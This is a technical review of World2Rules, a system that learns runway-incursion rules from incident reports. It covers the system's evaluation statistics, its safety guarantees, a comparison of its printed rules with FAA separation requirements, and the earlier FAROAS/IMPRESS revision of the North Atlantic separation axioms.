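| World2Rules, 300 reports | 94.0% | 39 | 0 |
| World2Rules, 10 reports | 52.5% | 16 | 1 |
| One ILP run, 300 reports | 50.8% | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, 300 reports | 70.4% | 25, 38 or 44 | 2, 26 or 37 |
| Flag everything | 66.7% | 44 | 44 |

Half the examples are unsafe, so flagging every example earns an F1 of 66.7%. That is higher than the F1 of the single ILP run, which caught 15 incursions with no false alarms, even though an alarm that always sounds is worthless. F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving routine cases unflagged, so it underrates cautious rules. By accuracy, the single ILP run scores 67% and flagging everything scores 50%. World2Rules scores 94% on both measures.

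World2Rules's F1 score was 23.6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's and 43.2 points higher than the single ILP run's. The paper's abstract gives these differences as "23.6% higher" and "43.2% higher", and PSC repeats them as percentage improvements. The relative improvements are about 34% and 85%.

If the 44 positive examples were a random sample of serious incursions, catching 39 of them would be consistent with a true recall of about 75% to 96%. Even with that uncertainty, the difference between 39 catches and 15 is too large to be due to chance.

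Wang and colleagues also trained the system on 10, 100 and 200 reports. F1 rose at every step up to 300 reports, mostly because recall rose from 36.4% to 88.6%. The number of routine scenes grew with the number of reports, so the experiment does not separate their effects. The added incidents probably account for most of the extra recall, since routine scenes can only rule clauses out.

### How strong were the competitors?

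In the single ILP run, Wang and colleagues extracted the facts in the same way, ran Popper once on everything and pruned the result. They did not check each pair or combine the pairs one at a time. They conclude that rules learned from unverified facts are too conservative to generalise.

If Popper accepts only rules that flag no negatives, one misread image of a routine scene can block a correct clause, even one that explains 50 incidents. A few such errors could leave rules that raise no false alarms but catch few incidents. World2Rules may be able to discard the misread scene instead.

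The comparison is good evidence that filtering helps, but it does not show whether the check on single pairs or the gradual combination helps more. A noise-tolerant learner such as MaxSynth would have been a stronger baseline, because it would accept one false positive to keep a clause that explains 50 incidents. Wang and colleagues name no such learner among their baselines.

The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker. GPT-4o wrote rules directly from the text of the incident reports. It was given no examples of routine traffic, which the rules should not flag, and no solver checked its rules or returned errors. It was also a 2024 model, two years old when the team presented the work. Three different results would give its F1 score of 70.4%. For example, its rules may have caught 25 incursions with two false alarms, which is respectable, or all 44 with 37 false alarms, which is close to flagging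 everything.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a newer model. The nearest evidence is *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model in place of the part of Popper that proposes hypotheses. Prolog still tested each proposal, and the model received the counterexamples when a proposal failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each solved all 30 tasks, taken from Popper's own benchmark suite, in fewer than two rounds on average. Popper also solved all 30, and much faster. The language models still solved every task when the researchers replaced the predicate names with meaningless labels, but they needed more rounds.

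This suggests that a newer model with routine examples and a solver's feedback would do far better than GPT-4o did without them. But the examples in those 30 tasks contained no errors, and World2Rules is designed to handle errors. A rule also counted as successful if it fit the supplied examples, so an incorrect rule could pass. On one task with no negative examples, GPT 5.4 Pro simplified a correct rule into an incorrect one that still passed.

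Other tests of newer models gave mixed results. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), three of four frontier models wrote logic theories that scored 100% on one visual question-answering dataset. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on another, mainly because its theory gave no answer to many questions. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found correct rules for simple visual patterns, but its rule for a harder pattern had low precision and recall. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports*, Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an aviation task, but the models looked for hazards in radio calls and weather reports and did not write rules.

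### What zero false alarms can show

World2Rules raised no false alarms on 44 negative examples. Even if these were a random sample of ordinary traffic, the result would rule out only false-alarm rates above about 6.6%, at 95% confidence, because a system with that rate would still raise no false alarms on 44 examples about one time in 20 (0.934⁴⁴ ≈ 0.05). But the negative examples come from the same 38 incursion scenarios as the positive ones, so they are not a sample of ordinary traffic.

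A much lower rate would still be a problem. Chicago O'Hare had 857,392 take-offs and landings in 2025, according to FOX 13 News' *Chicago unseats Atlanta as airport with most flights*, or about 2,350 a day. If a monitor made one judgement per take-off or landing and raised a false alarm 1% of the time, controllers would get 23 or 24 false alarms a day, about one an hour. One judgement per take-off or landing is a low estimate, since 30 aircraft and vehicles on the field form 435 pairs at any moment.

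Real incursions are far less frequent than false alarms. Kolomiiets calculates a rate of 29.4 incursions per million operations at US airports with control towers between fiscal years 2008 and 2024. At that rate, O'Hare would have about 25 incursions a year, most of them minor, compared with about 8,600 false alarms. Even if the rules caught 88.6% of the incursions, only about 0.3% of alarms would be real. Incursion rates vary a lot between airports, and an airport one standard deviation above the mean has 2.84 times the national rate. With O'Hare's traffic, such an airport would still have about 120 false alarms for every incursion.

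For half the alarms to be real at the national rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 26 per million. A test could support that figure with 95% confidence if the rules raised no false alarms in about 115,000 randomly chosen routine cases. Amelia contains more than enough recorded traffic for this test.

The current rules would probably do badly on such a test. Controllers routinely let traffic cross a runway when the next arrival is still miles away. The rule about crossing in front of a landing aircraft takes no account of distance or time, so it would flag many of these crossings.

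The hand-written rules classified every example in the test set correctly. They could not have done so if the set had included both a safe crossing of this kind and a near-collision, each correctly labeled, unless some irrelevant fact happened to distinguish the two. So the check that the vocabulary was sufficient also shows that the test left out the cases where the vocabulary is insufficient.

Wang and colleagues list the cause of this problem as a limitation. Their model is static, so it describes a configuration but not how it changes over time. They propose adding temporal reasoning and predicates that allow for uncertainty. The test also did not cover use on predicted movements, which Lindahl describes.

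### The theorem and the pruning proposition

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about the rules at the end of Level 3, when the system has combined the pairs but has not yet pruned any rules. They show that these rules flag every positive example that the system has accepted, and none of the negative ones.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from the acceptance test. The system stores new rules only when they classify the whole enlarged collection correctly, and otherwise leaves the collection and the stored rules unchanged. The stored rules therefore fit the collection after every step, including the last. The theorem also assumes that every admitted rule is negative-safe, but the acceptance test already ensures this.

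The guarantee covers only the examples that the system kept. It would still hold if the system had discarded 299 of the 300 pairs and learned one rule from the last pair. The number of pairs kept therefore matters for judging the result, but Wang and colleagues do not report it. The theorem also takes the extracted facts as given, so rules that fit a misread image count as correct.

The discarded pairs can include a real incident. Suppose an aircraft lines up by mistake with a taxiway where other aircraft are waiting, and pulls up at the last moment. The vocabulary has no predicate for landing on a taxiway, so the language model might record the aircraft as landing on the runway it was cleared for, and another as being on a taxiway. The same facts describe an ordinary scene in which one aircraft lands while another taxis. If the collection contains such a scene as a negative example, with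 otherwise matching facts, Popper cannot separate the two and the system discards the incident as inconsistent. The theorem still holds, but the final rules do not reflect the incident.

According to the pruning proposition, the rules remain negative-safe after Level 4 because deleting a rule cannot make the others flag more pairs. This reasoning depends on Popper's clauses not containing "unless". If one rule flagged crossings unless the runway was closed, and a second learned rule defined when a runway is closed, deleting the second rule would make the first flag more pairs.

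Wang and colleagues call this result "Safety Preservation", but "safety" here means only that the rules do not flag the accepted routine examples. An empty set of rules would also satisfy the proposition, although it would never warn anyone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that after pruning they can no longer guarantee that the rules catch all the accepted incidents, which is the more important guarantee for a runway monitor.

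The printed rule about the extended area of a runway can flag two aircraft coming in to land one behind the other, which happens all day at a busy airport. By the proposition, the final rules flag no accepted negative example, so no accepted routine scene can contain such a pair with the facts recorded in the order that the rule requires. Either the sampled scenes did not show successive arrivals, or the vision-language model described them differently.

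### The largest consistent collection

The procedure can miss the largest consistent collection. Suppose there are three pairs, and A conflicts with both B and C, which are compatible with each other. If A comes first, the system accepts it and rejects the other two. It then keeps only A, although B and C together form the largest consistent collection.

The system does achieve a weaker result. If Popper completed every search, no rejected pair could be added back whole at the end of a run, because a pair that conflicts with the accepted ones still conflicts after more are added. In the example, neither B nor C fits with A, so the collection cannot grow, even though a larger one exists.

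Random reordering solves this small case easily, because A comes first in only two of the six possible orders and the other four lead to B and C. But it works less well with many separate conflicts. With 30 such groups of three pairs, and no conflicts between groups, the largest consistent collection has 60 pairs. A random order gets each group right with probability 2/3, so it keeps 50 pairs on average. It gets all 30 groups right with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. The best of ten random orders would typically keep about 54 pairs.

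Some of these conflicts come from misread data, and others arise because the vocabulary describes a dangerous event and a safe one with the same facts. More predicates would reduce the second kind. Wang and colleagues list the fixed vocabulary of 13 predicates as a limitation, but warn that a larger one would expand Popper's search. Cropper and Morel's counting method gives about 683,000 combinations of conditions for a vocabulary of ten possible conditions, with four variables and up to three conditions per clause. Doubling the vocabulary to 20 conditions increases the number of combinations eightfold, to about 5.5 million. World2Rules has to repeat the search every time it considers another pair. Wang and colleagues suggest better search heuristics or splitting the vocabulary into parts.

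## Checking learned runway rules against air traffic control requirements

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on example scenes but did not compare them with the procedures that air traffic controllers must follow. They note only that the rules correspond to recognised categories of runway incursion. Readers can make the comparison by hand, but only for the three of the 15 rules that the paper prints. If a printed rule flags a permitted operation, the full set flags it too, because adding rules never removes a flag, but an unprinted rule may catch a forbidden operation that the printed rules miss.

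US controllers follow FAA Order JO 7110.65, *Air Traffic Control* (2026). Change 3 to the current edition took effect on 9 July 2026.

### When an aircraft may wait on a runway that another is approaching

One of the printed rules flags two aircraft when one is landing on a runway where the other is holding. Aircraft often hold there because a controller has told them to "line up and wait", meaning to taxi onto the runway and stop, ready for take-off. The FAA's *Section 9. Departure Procedures and Separation* sets conditions for this practice, which depend on whether the tower has a safety logic system. This software projects movements on the airfield and sounds an alarm when it predicts a collision.

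If that system is in full alert mode, the cloud ceiling is at least 800 feet, and visibility is at least 2 miles, the controller may clear one aircraft to land while another is lined up on the same runway. Otherwise, the controller may not give the landing clearance until the waiting aircraft has left the runway or started its take-off roll. This restricts only the clearance, so the arriving aircraft can continue its approach without a landing clearance while the other one waits. At any tower, the controller must tell the waiting aircraft about the closest arrival within 6 flying miles, so the FAA expects arrivals to be that close.

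Under the FAA's *Chapter 3. Airport Traffic Control*, the arriving aircraft may not cross the landing threshold until the departing aircraft has passed the far end of the runway, or is airborne and far enough from the threshold (6,000 feet if either aircraft is an airliner).

Suppose an airliner lines up when the next arrival is 4 nautical miles out and flying at 140 knots. The arrival will reach the threshold in 4/140 of an hour, or about 103 seconds. The World2Rules paper does not define `landing_runway`, so the check assumes that the five-mile limit from Patrikar's prototype still applies. It also assumes that the departing airliner is airborne and 6,000 feet from the threshold 45 seconds after starting its roll, which is plausible for a jet.

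| Seconds until the arrival reaches the threshold | Distance of the arrival (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 129 | 5 | The arrival starts to count as landing |
| 103 | 4 | The airliner lines up, and the rule starts to flag the pair |
| 45 | 1.75 | Last moment for the airliner to start its roll |
| 13 | 0.5 | The airliner has been waiting for 90 seconds |
| 0 | 0 | The required separation must exist |

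The controller has 58 seconds to get the airliner rolling. If the airliner starts rolling after 30 seconds, nobody has broken a requirement, but the rule has flagged the pair for all 30 seconds. So the rule flags a permitted operation at towers with and without safety logic.

The table includes the 90-second mark because, according to a note in an unofficial copy of the departure procedures, *Section 9. Departure Procedures and Separation*, an aircraft should not wait in position for more than 90 seconds without further instructions. In this example, the arrival would be half a mile from the runway when that time ran out, so the limit gives little protection.

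The predicate `holding_on_runway` also covers an aircraft that has landed but not yet left the runway. A controller may clear the next arrival to land behind it after determining that the required separation will exist at the threshold, which the FAA calls anticipating separation. In daylight, a small single-engine propeller aircraft may cross the threshold while another that has landed is still on the runway, at least 3,000 feet from the threshold. In that case, the rule would flag a permitted landing right up to touchdown.

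### Swapping the two aircraft

The printed rules are not symmetric, like the clause Popper found for the four invented scenes. The rules about holding and crossing apply only if the landing aircraft comes second.

Always putting the landing aircraft second would not solve the problem, because the third printed rule, about a runway's extended area, puts it first. The unprinted rules may include mirror images of these three, in which case the full set could be symmetric. A developer who did not want to rely on that could add two lines:

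```
alert(A, B) :- collision(A, B).
alert(A, B) :- collision(B, A).
```

The monitor would then use `alert`, which gives the same answer in both orders. But Wang and colleagues' proof that the rules flag none of the accepted negative examples would not apply to `alert`. Suppose a routine scene has b1 landing while b2 waits on the runway, and the example file lists only `neg(collision(b1, b2))`. The rule yields `collision(b2, b1)`, which training accepts because it is not on the list. But `alert` flags the pair in both orders, including the one listed as safe. The developer would have to run the symmetric rules on all the negative examples again.

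### Searching for a disagreement

A solver can look for disagreements systematically if someone writes both the rule and the requirement as formulas. The following model covers two aeroplanes and one runway, with five quantities:

- `h`: one aeroplane is lined up and waiting
- `d`: the other's distance from the threshold in nautical miles, from 0 to 10
- `c`: the approaching aeroplane has a landing clearance
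- `s`: the tower's safety logic is in full alert mode
- `w`: the ceiling and visibility meet the minimums

The learned rule and the requirement are then:

```
flag   = h and d <= 5
breach = (h and c and not (s and w)) or (h and d = 0)
```

The first half of `breach` is the restriction on landing clearances, and the second half describes an arrival crossing the threshold while the other aeroplane is still waiting. Formally, the requirement is that `breach` is false at every moment.

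A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values that make such a formula true, or proves that there are none. To find a false alarm, one gives it the formula `flag and not breach`. The flag requires `h` to be true and `d` to be at most 5. For there to be no breach, `d` cannot be 0, and the landing clearance `c` can be true only if `s` and `w` are both true. The solver might set `c = false`, which lets `d` be any distance above 0 and up to 5, and return `d = 4`. This is the earlier example at a tower that has withheld the landing clearance. If one adds the condition that `c` is true, `s` and `w` must be true as well, and the solver returns the same scene at a tower with working safety logic and good weather.

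The opposite query, `breach and not flag`, also has a solution. If an aeroplane is waiting and the rule does not flag the situation, the arrival must be more than 5 miles out, so any breach must come from the clearance. The solver could return `d = 6`, `c = true` and `s = false`, which means that a controller without safety logic has cleared an aeroplane to land from 6 miles out while another is lined up. This is forbidden, but the printed rule does not flag it.

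With distances in whole miles, there are only 88 scenes with an aeroplane lined up, few enough to count.

| | Requirement broken | Operation permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the pair | 23 | 25 |
| Rule is silent | 15 | 25 |

The rule and the requirement disagree on 40 of the 88 possible scenes, with 25 false alarms and 15 missed breaches. These counts don't give a false-alarm rate because they don't show how often each scene occurs. Rules that the paper doesn't print might catch some of the missed breaches, but they can't remove the false alarms.

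If neither query had returned a solution, that would have proved that the rule and the requirement agree on every scene in the model. No finite number of test cases can prove this when distance is continuous. But the proof would depend on a person having correctly translated the order's text into formulas, and an error in `breach` would make it worthless.

### What the predicates cannot express

The solver can also test whether the vocabulary is detailed enough to express the requirement. Given two copies of the model, it searches for two scenes in which the same predicates are true but only one scene breaks the requirement. For example, in both scenes an arriving aeroplane cleared to land is 4 miles out, another aeroplane is lined up and the weather is good, but only one tower has working safety logic. World2Rules would describe both scenes with the same facts about landing and holding,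 so no rule in this vocabulary can classify both correctly, however many reports the system learns from.

Many such pairs exist because the vocabulary lacks most of the quantities that the requirements use. For same-runway separation, the FAA divides aircraft into three categories: roughly, small single-engine propeller aircraft (I), small twin-engine ones (II), and everything else, including airliners (III).

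| Requirement | What the predicates lack |
|---|---|
| By day, a landed aircraft may still be on the runway when a Category I or II aircraft lands behind it, if it is itself Category I or II and at least 3,000 or 4,500 feet from the threshold | Distance, aircraft category, daylight |
| A departing aircraft must have passed the runway end before the next arrival crosses the threshold, or be airborne and 3,000, 4,500 or 6,000 feet away, depending on category | Distance, aircraft category, whether it is airborne |
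| An arrival may not have a landing clearance while another aircraft is lined up, unless safety logic and weather allow it | Clearances, tower equipment, weather |
| An arrival on an intersecting runway may not cross the threshold until the other aircraft is out of the way, for example past the intersection | Position relative to the intersection |
| An aircraft taking off behind one that leaves strong turbulence must wait two, three or four minutes, depending on the types and the runway | Elapsed time, turbulence category |

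Intersecting runways are a partial exception, since the vocabulary includes `intersecting_runways`. Popper could learn that two aircraft are in danger if they are landing on intersecting runways, but this rule would flag every such pair within five miles, even when the first aircraft will clear the intersection long before the second arrives. Together, `holding_on_runway` and `holding_short_runway` can describe an aircraft that has landed and stopped before the intersection, but no predicate describes one that has already passed it. The FAA also requires separation when the aircraft's flight paths intersect but their runways don't, and `intersecting_runways` is false for those runways.

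None of the three printed rules covers take-offs. Under the FAA's departure procedures, an aircraft may not start its take-off roll until the aircraft that landed ahead of it is clear of the runway. A clause combining `takeoff_runway` for one aircraft with `holding_on_runway` for the other would also flag an aircraft taking off while the next one lines up behind it, which is normal practice, because the vocabulary has no predicate for which aircraft is in front. Some of the 12 unprinted rules probably deal with take-offs, since the test scenarios of Wang and colleagues include crossings during a take-off roll and the full set caught most of the unsafe examples, but those rules would be limited to the same ten predicates.

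The requirements also change over time. In January, Change 2 to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026) added a new set of wake turbulence categories to the order. Neighbouring facilities can also agree on joint procedures, although these normally may not reduce the order's minimum separation, according to the FAA's *Section 1. Introduction*. A rule set that passed a comparison in 2025 would therefore need a new comparison after each change, and possibly a separate one for each airport. Repeating the solver's search takes little work once someone has updated the formulas.

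### What to change when a rule and a requirement disagree

The most direct response is to correct the rule, but no condition in the existing vocabulary would separate the permitted scenes from the forbidden ones if added to it. Deleting the rule would remove the false alarms, but also the warning about an aircraft touching down on an occupied runway.

A new predicate such as `cleared_to_land(B, R)` would help in principle, but it would appear only in the positive examples, because incident reports often mention clearances while Amelia's traffic recordings contain no radio calls. Popper might then learn that landing clearances are dangerous. To avoid this, the team would need recordings of the tower's radio traffic that match the tracks.

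Correcting the definition of `landing_runway` looks more promising. A light aircraft at 70 knots takes twice as long to fly five miles as a jet at 140 knots, so a time limit would make more sense than a distance. If the predicate were true only when the aircraft was within 45 seconds of the threshold, the rule would start to flag the jet at 1.75 miles. In the whole-mile model, it would flag 5 permitted scenes instead of 25. Those five warnings are useful because a waiting airliner that has not started to roll by then can no longer get far enough ahead.

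Missed breaches would rise from 15 to 27, all of them landing clearances that the controller gave too early. This is a serious fault if the rule is meant to audit controllers, but a much smaller one if it is meant to warn of collisions. The 45-second limit also suits only a departing airliner. An aircraft that has landed and is about to turn off the runway needs a different limit, so `holding_on_runway` should be split into two predicates. The team would then have to extract the facts again and relearn the rules, because Popper learned the current rules using the old definitions.

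The requirement may also permit something dangerous, in which case the learned rule is right to flag it. A possible example is the permission to clear an arrival to land while another aircraft is lined up on the runway. If a controller forgets the waiting aircraft at a tower without safety logic, the arrival should have no landing clearance, and its pilot has to break off the approach. At a tower with safety logic, the pilot may already have a clearance and will land unless someone notices the other aircraft or the alarm sounds in time, so safety depends heavily on the alarm.

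The FAA's accident analysis suggests that forgetting is the main danger. Its guidance for pilots, *Section 2. Departure Procedures*, reports that in accidents and incidents involving aircraft holding in position, two minutes or more passed between the instruction to line up and the event, such as another aircraft landing over the waiting one or going around. An arrival at 140 knots covers about 4.7 miles in two minutes. If these arrivals flew at a similar speed, they were at least that far away when the other aircraft was told to line up, so the spacing would have looked comfortable. The length of the wait may therefore predict danger better than the arrival's distance at the start, but World2Rules has no predicate for waiting time.

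This finding covers only the cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how much riskier long waits are. Suppose nine in ten such incidents follow a wait of two minutes or more. A long wait is then about 890 times as risky as a short one if 1% of all waits last that long, but nine times as risky if half do. Amelia's tracks could supply the share of waits that are long, since they show second by second how long each aircraft stood on the runway. If the risk for long waits is high, the FAA would have reason to make the 90-second advice a firm limit, and Wang and colleagues would have reason to add a predicate for waiting time.

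## The Atlantic separation rules: correcting expert-written rules from recorded flights

Comparing a learned rule with a requirement works only if the requirement has been translated into logic correctly. In the 1990s, two British projects worked on this translation for the rules that keep aircraft apart over the eastern North Atlantic. The first, FAROAS, wrote the rules as several hundred logical axioms. Its successor, IMPRESS, ran the axioms on recorded flights and used machine learning to find and repair the faulty ones. Unlike World2Rules, which learns rules from scratch, IMPRESS started from rules that experts had checked and assumed they were nearly right. Neither FAROAS nor IMPRESS needed a neural model, because flight plans already come in coded form.

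Controllers at Prestwick in Scotland and Shannon in Ireland manage this airspace, which they call Shanwick. In the early 1990s, the UK's National Air Traffic Services (NATS) was developing new software for them and wanted an exact statement of when two planned flights conflict. *A Requirements Capture Method* (McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues, 1995) describes how the FAROAS team wrote one, mainly from the controllers' manual. The team chose a form of first-order logic, which allows "unless" and "if and only if", and gave the predicates long names such as `is_at_or_later_than` so that controllers could read the axioms almost as English.

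### From a flight plan to a conflict

West and McCluskey (2001), in *The Application of Machine Learning Tools*, print part of the record of a westbound flight on 15 April 1997, with its call sign replaced by XXXX:

```
57/010   57/020   58/030
1042     1122     1203
350      350      350
```

Each column is a point on the route, with its latitude and longitude, the planned time and the flight level, which is the altitude in hundreds of feet. XXXX was due at 57° north, 10° west at 10:42 and at 57° north, 20° west at 11:22, flying at 35,000 feet. A program cuts the route into straight segments and writes each one as a fact. In shortened notation, the first is:

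`segment(xxxx, point(57, 10, 1042), point(57, 20, 1122), fl(350), mach(0.86))`

The top axiom defines a conflict between two flight plans, P and Q:

`in_oceanic_conflict(P, Q) :- segment_of(S, P), segment_of(T, Q), segments_conflict(S, T).`

Two plans are "in oceanic conflict" if any segment of one conflicts with any segment of the other. Aircraft can be separated vertically, laterally (sideways) or longitudinally (along the track, usually measured in minutes), and two segments conflict only if the aircraft have none of these separations. Lower-level axioms set how much separation is necessary, depending on factors such as speed, altitude and navigation equipment.

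Another flight that day, YYYY, was due at 57° north, 20° west at 34,000 feet, four minutes before XXXX. The axioms required 2,000 feet of vertical or 15 minutes of longitudinal separation. The two aircraft had neither and were also too close laterally, so the program reported a conflict. But controllers had cleared both flights, so either the controllers or the axioms were wrong.

### Five checks and their limits

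The FAROAS team had checked the axioms in five ways before handing them over.

| Check | What the team did | Result and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A parser compared every axiom with a fixed grammar | Found a great many errors, but only errors of form |
| Testing | A program translated the axioms into Prolog, and the team compared its verdicts with the experts' | Found a few errors, including two about vertical separation that experts had missed in meetings |
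| Expert reading | Controllers read the axioms in structured English | Found errors from trivial to serious, but was too slow to cover every axiom |
| Proof | The team proved by hand that a reduced set of axioms contained no contradiction | Found one error, but consistent axioms can still be wrong |
| Simulation | Controllers entered flight plans and asked for the reasons behind each verdict | Became available only at the end of the project |

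The team repeated the tests until they all passed, but a test can pass even when an axiom is wrong. Suppose an axiom requires 2,000 feet of vertical separation where the manual requires 1,000. A test with two aircraft 500 feet apart will still give the right answer, "conflict". Only a test with a separation between 1,000 and 2,000 feet can expose the mistake.

A failed test is not much more helpful, because each verdict depends on many axioms and the test does not show which one is wrong. The program can print a proof tree, which branches from the verdict into the axioms and facts that support it. But even a simplified tree for a conflict between two flights was 30 or 40 pages long.

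Expert readers can point directly to a wrong axiom. *The Validation of Formal Specifications of Requirements* (McCluskey, Porteous and colleagues, 1996) describes an axiom that required 4,000 feet between two aircraft if at least one was supersonic and both were above 45,000 feet. Participants in the last validation meeting changed 45,000 feet to 43,000. Such an error is quick to fix once noticed, but the model had several hundred axioms, and experts had time for only some of them.

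### Finding the axiom to blame

IMPRESS added theory revision, which changes an existing set of clauses as little as possible to fit the examples better. NATS supplied batches of several hundred flight plans that controllers had cleared on a given day. The program compared each flight with, say, the 20 cleared before it, which gives nearly 10,000 comparisons for 500 flights. Since controllers had cleared all the flights, every conflict the program reported counted as a false positive.

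This method supplies almost unlimited negative examples. Air traffic experts had to invent the positive examples, which were pairs of conflicting flights, and they produced only a handful. As a result, the recorded flights could show that an axiom was too strict, but rarely that it was too lenient. For example, properly separated flights would still satisfy an axiom that required 500 feet where the manual required 1,000.

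Some of the labels were also wrong. When the team replayed several apparent false positives on a graphical display, they saw that the flights really were in conflict. NATS had sent invalid data by mistake. An automatic learner would have treated these pairs of flights as safe and might have weakened a correct axiom to fit them.

The next step, blame assignment, uses the proof trees of the false positives. The program counts how many of these trees contain each clause and ranks the clauses by that count. A clause involved in 30 false conflicts is more likely to be wrong than one involved in two. However, the clause that defines a conflict is part of every tree, so it would always rank first. The researchers therefore excluded clauses that they trusted. McCluskey and West (1998) report in *Towards the Automated Debugging and Maintenance of Logic-based Requirements Models* that they typically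 left 122 of about 2,000 clauses open to revision, though most of the 2,000 were facts about particular flights. They also limited the changes to conditions that compare ordered quantities, such as altitudes and times, because earlier checks had shown that errors tended to occur there.

Blame assignment also has to cover clauses that cause a false conflict by failing. For example, the required longitudinal separation may be 10 minutes if certain conditions hold and 15 minutes otherwise. If the clause stating those conditions is too strict, it fails for flights that should qualify, and the program requires 15 minutes. The faulty clause appears in the proof only in negated form. Standard methods for building proof trees could not handle this kind of program, so the team wrote a method that records failed clauses as well as successful ones.

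### Repairing the 2,000-foot rule

By April 1997, a new standard allowed suitable aircraft to fly 1,000 feet apart at some altitudes where the old rules required 2,000. The axioms still contained the old rules, so West and McCluskey tested whether the program could infer the change from a day of flights under the new standard. In about 5,000 comparisons of flights from 15 April, the program reported 82 false conflicts. Blame assignment pointed to several clauses, including one that required 2,000 feet between two subsonic aircraft if at least one was above 29,000 feet.

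To repair a clause of this kind, the program looks at the values that each ordered quantity takes in the false positives. If the lowest value of x is c and the highest is d, it replaces a condition E(x) with

E(x) and not (c ≤ x ≤ d)

so that the clause no longer applies in that range. Any true conflicts in the training set can make the range smaller, because the repair must not turn them into misses. With more than one quantity, the program removes a box instead of an interval.

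The false positives involved flight levels from 330 to 370. Without its supersonic half, the repaired clause in McCluskey and West's version amounts to:

```
min_vertical_separation(A, B, 2000) :-
    both_subsonic(A, B),
    one_or_both_above(A, B, fl(290)),
    not both_between(A, B, fl(330), fl(370)).
```

The range matches the new standard exactly, although nobody had given the program that standard. The clause no longer requires 2,000 feet of vertical separation between XXXX and YYYY, which were at 35,000 and 34,000 feet. Popper could not have learned the clause in this form, because it does not use negation in its clauses.

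The match was partly luck. The program found the upper limit because some aircraft in the falsely reported pairs were at 37,000 feet. If none had flown above 36,000 feet that day, the learned band would have ended there, and the clause would still have fitted every flight in the batch.

West and McCluskey's version also limited the removal of the 2,000-foot requirement to speeds between Mach 0.80 and 0.86 (80% to 86% of the speed of sound), so an aircraft at Mach 0.79 could still need 2,000 feet. This range was the usual speed of subsonic aircraft over the Atlantic, not part of the new standard. The procedure therefore produced one correct boundary and one spurious one from the same flights, and someone who knew the standard had to tell them apart.

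The new standard also changed when 1,000 feet was enough, but the printed repair only removes the 2,000-foot requirement. Unless someone also extended the 1,000-foot clause to the band, the axioms would set no vertical minimum there. Cleared flights would not reveal this mistake, because it causes missed conflicts, not false ones. The 12 true conflicts in the training set could have revealed it, but only if at least one involved two aircraft in the band.

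McCluskey and West give some different details in an earlier account, apparently of the same experiment: 96 false conflicts in 5,040 comparisons and a processing time of about two days. They note that the repaired clause was much harder to read than the hand-written one and that an engineer had to translate it back into the original notation. The band has since changed, and according to ICAO's *NAT Doc 007* (2026), reduced vertical separation now applies throughout the North Atlantic region. A clause that was right in 1997 would therefore raise false alarms again.

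### A misread line in the manual

The 2,000-foot rule was out of date, but IMPRESS also found an axiom that had been wrong from the start. On 4 January 1996, before the change in vertical separation, the program reported 33 false conflicts in 5,070 comparisons. The proof trees suggested that it required too much longitudinal separation.

The team had too few examples of real conflicts to revise the whole model, so it asked only when the required longitudinal separation is 10 minutes. The false conflicts supplied 25 cases in which the program should have returned 10 minutes but did not. Another 50 cases came from cleared pairs of flights that were too close vertically but that the program had passed with a 10-minute minimum. Since controllers had cleared these flights, 10 minutes was probably right, but no expert had confirmed the value for each pair, and the labels came partly from the axioms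 being corrected.

This time the program kept the numbers and replaced the comparisons. For instance, it can change "above" to "at or above", or "earlier than" to "at or earlier than", and keep the change that works best. After it altered two clauses, the rules gave the correct result in 74 of the 75 cases.

One of the two, clause 1047, covers two aircraft that have both reported passing a common point and are now on the same or diverging tracks. When the researchers went back to the manual, they found that the clause was wrong because FAROAS had misread the manual's reference to the time at which the program checks for a conflict. The clause had contributed to the false conflicts only by failing, so a simpler method of assigning blame would have missed it.

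The program found a clause that did not fit the flights, and a person then confirmed from the manual that the clause was wrong. This is stronger evidence than the score of 74 out of 75, because the manual is independent of the flight data.

### How far the errors fell

McCluskey and West report that errors fell from about 2% of tests to 0.1%. West and McCluskey's later paper reports a smaller, tenfold reduction, to less than 0.5%. Neither paper compares the first and last versions of the axioms on the same batch of flights, so the difference in error rates may come from the choice of days. The 2% is also close to the rate in the vertical separation experiment, which produced 96 false conflicts in 5,040 comparisons (1.9%). If the 2% figure came from that experiment, much of the improvement came from updating one rule.

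Learning produced only part of the reduction, since the researchers also read test logs, replayed flights and studied individual proofs. In one case, two aircraft differed in speed by Mach 0.02, but Prolog computed the difference as 0.0199999 and treated it as unequal to 0.02. The axiom was correct, but its translation to Prolog was faulty. In other cases, aircraft missed the required separation by a very small margin, and the researchers suspected the axioms' geometry, which treated the Earth as locally flat. A learner could have removed these false conflicts by slightly reducing the required separation, but that would have hidden the real cause and made the rule less safe.

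These figures are rates of false alarms. The great majority of the roughly 30,000 tests used cleared flights, so they give almost no information about how many real conflicts the axioms would miss. West and McCluskey warn that a learner given only false positives could remove them all by lowering the required separation to zero. A 0.5% false-alarm rate is also high for daily use, because it would produce about 50 false conflicts in a day with 10,000 comparisons.

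West and McCluskey conclude that learning tools can help to maintain safety rules, provided that engineers adapt the tools to the application, a human expert directs them, and other checks accompany them. Their experience with FORTE, an existing program for theory revision, supports the need for adaptation. FORTE could not handle compound terms such as `fl(350)`, so the team had to replace them with extra conditions stating each variable's type. FORTE then deleted some of these conditions because the shorter clauses scored better on the examples. The spurious speed range supports the need for an expert, and the rounding error supports the need for other checks.

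### Checking the Atlantic tables without flights

IMPRESS treated the controllers' manual as correct. But the official rules can be ambiguous, and comparing axioms with flights is a poor way to detect ambiguity. Day, Joyce and Pelletier (1997) examined the rules directly in *Formalization and Analysis of the Separation Minima for the North Atlantic Region*. They worked from a 1992 document that Transport Canada published on behalf of an ICAO planning group, and one of the three was an air traffic control expert.

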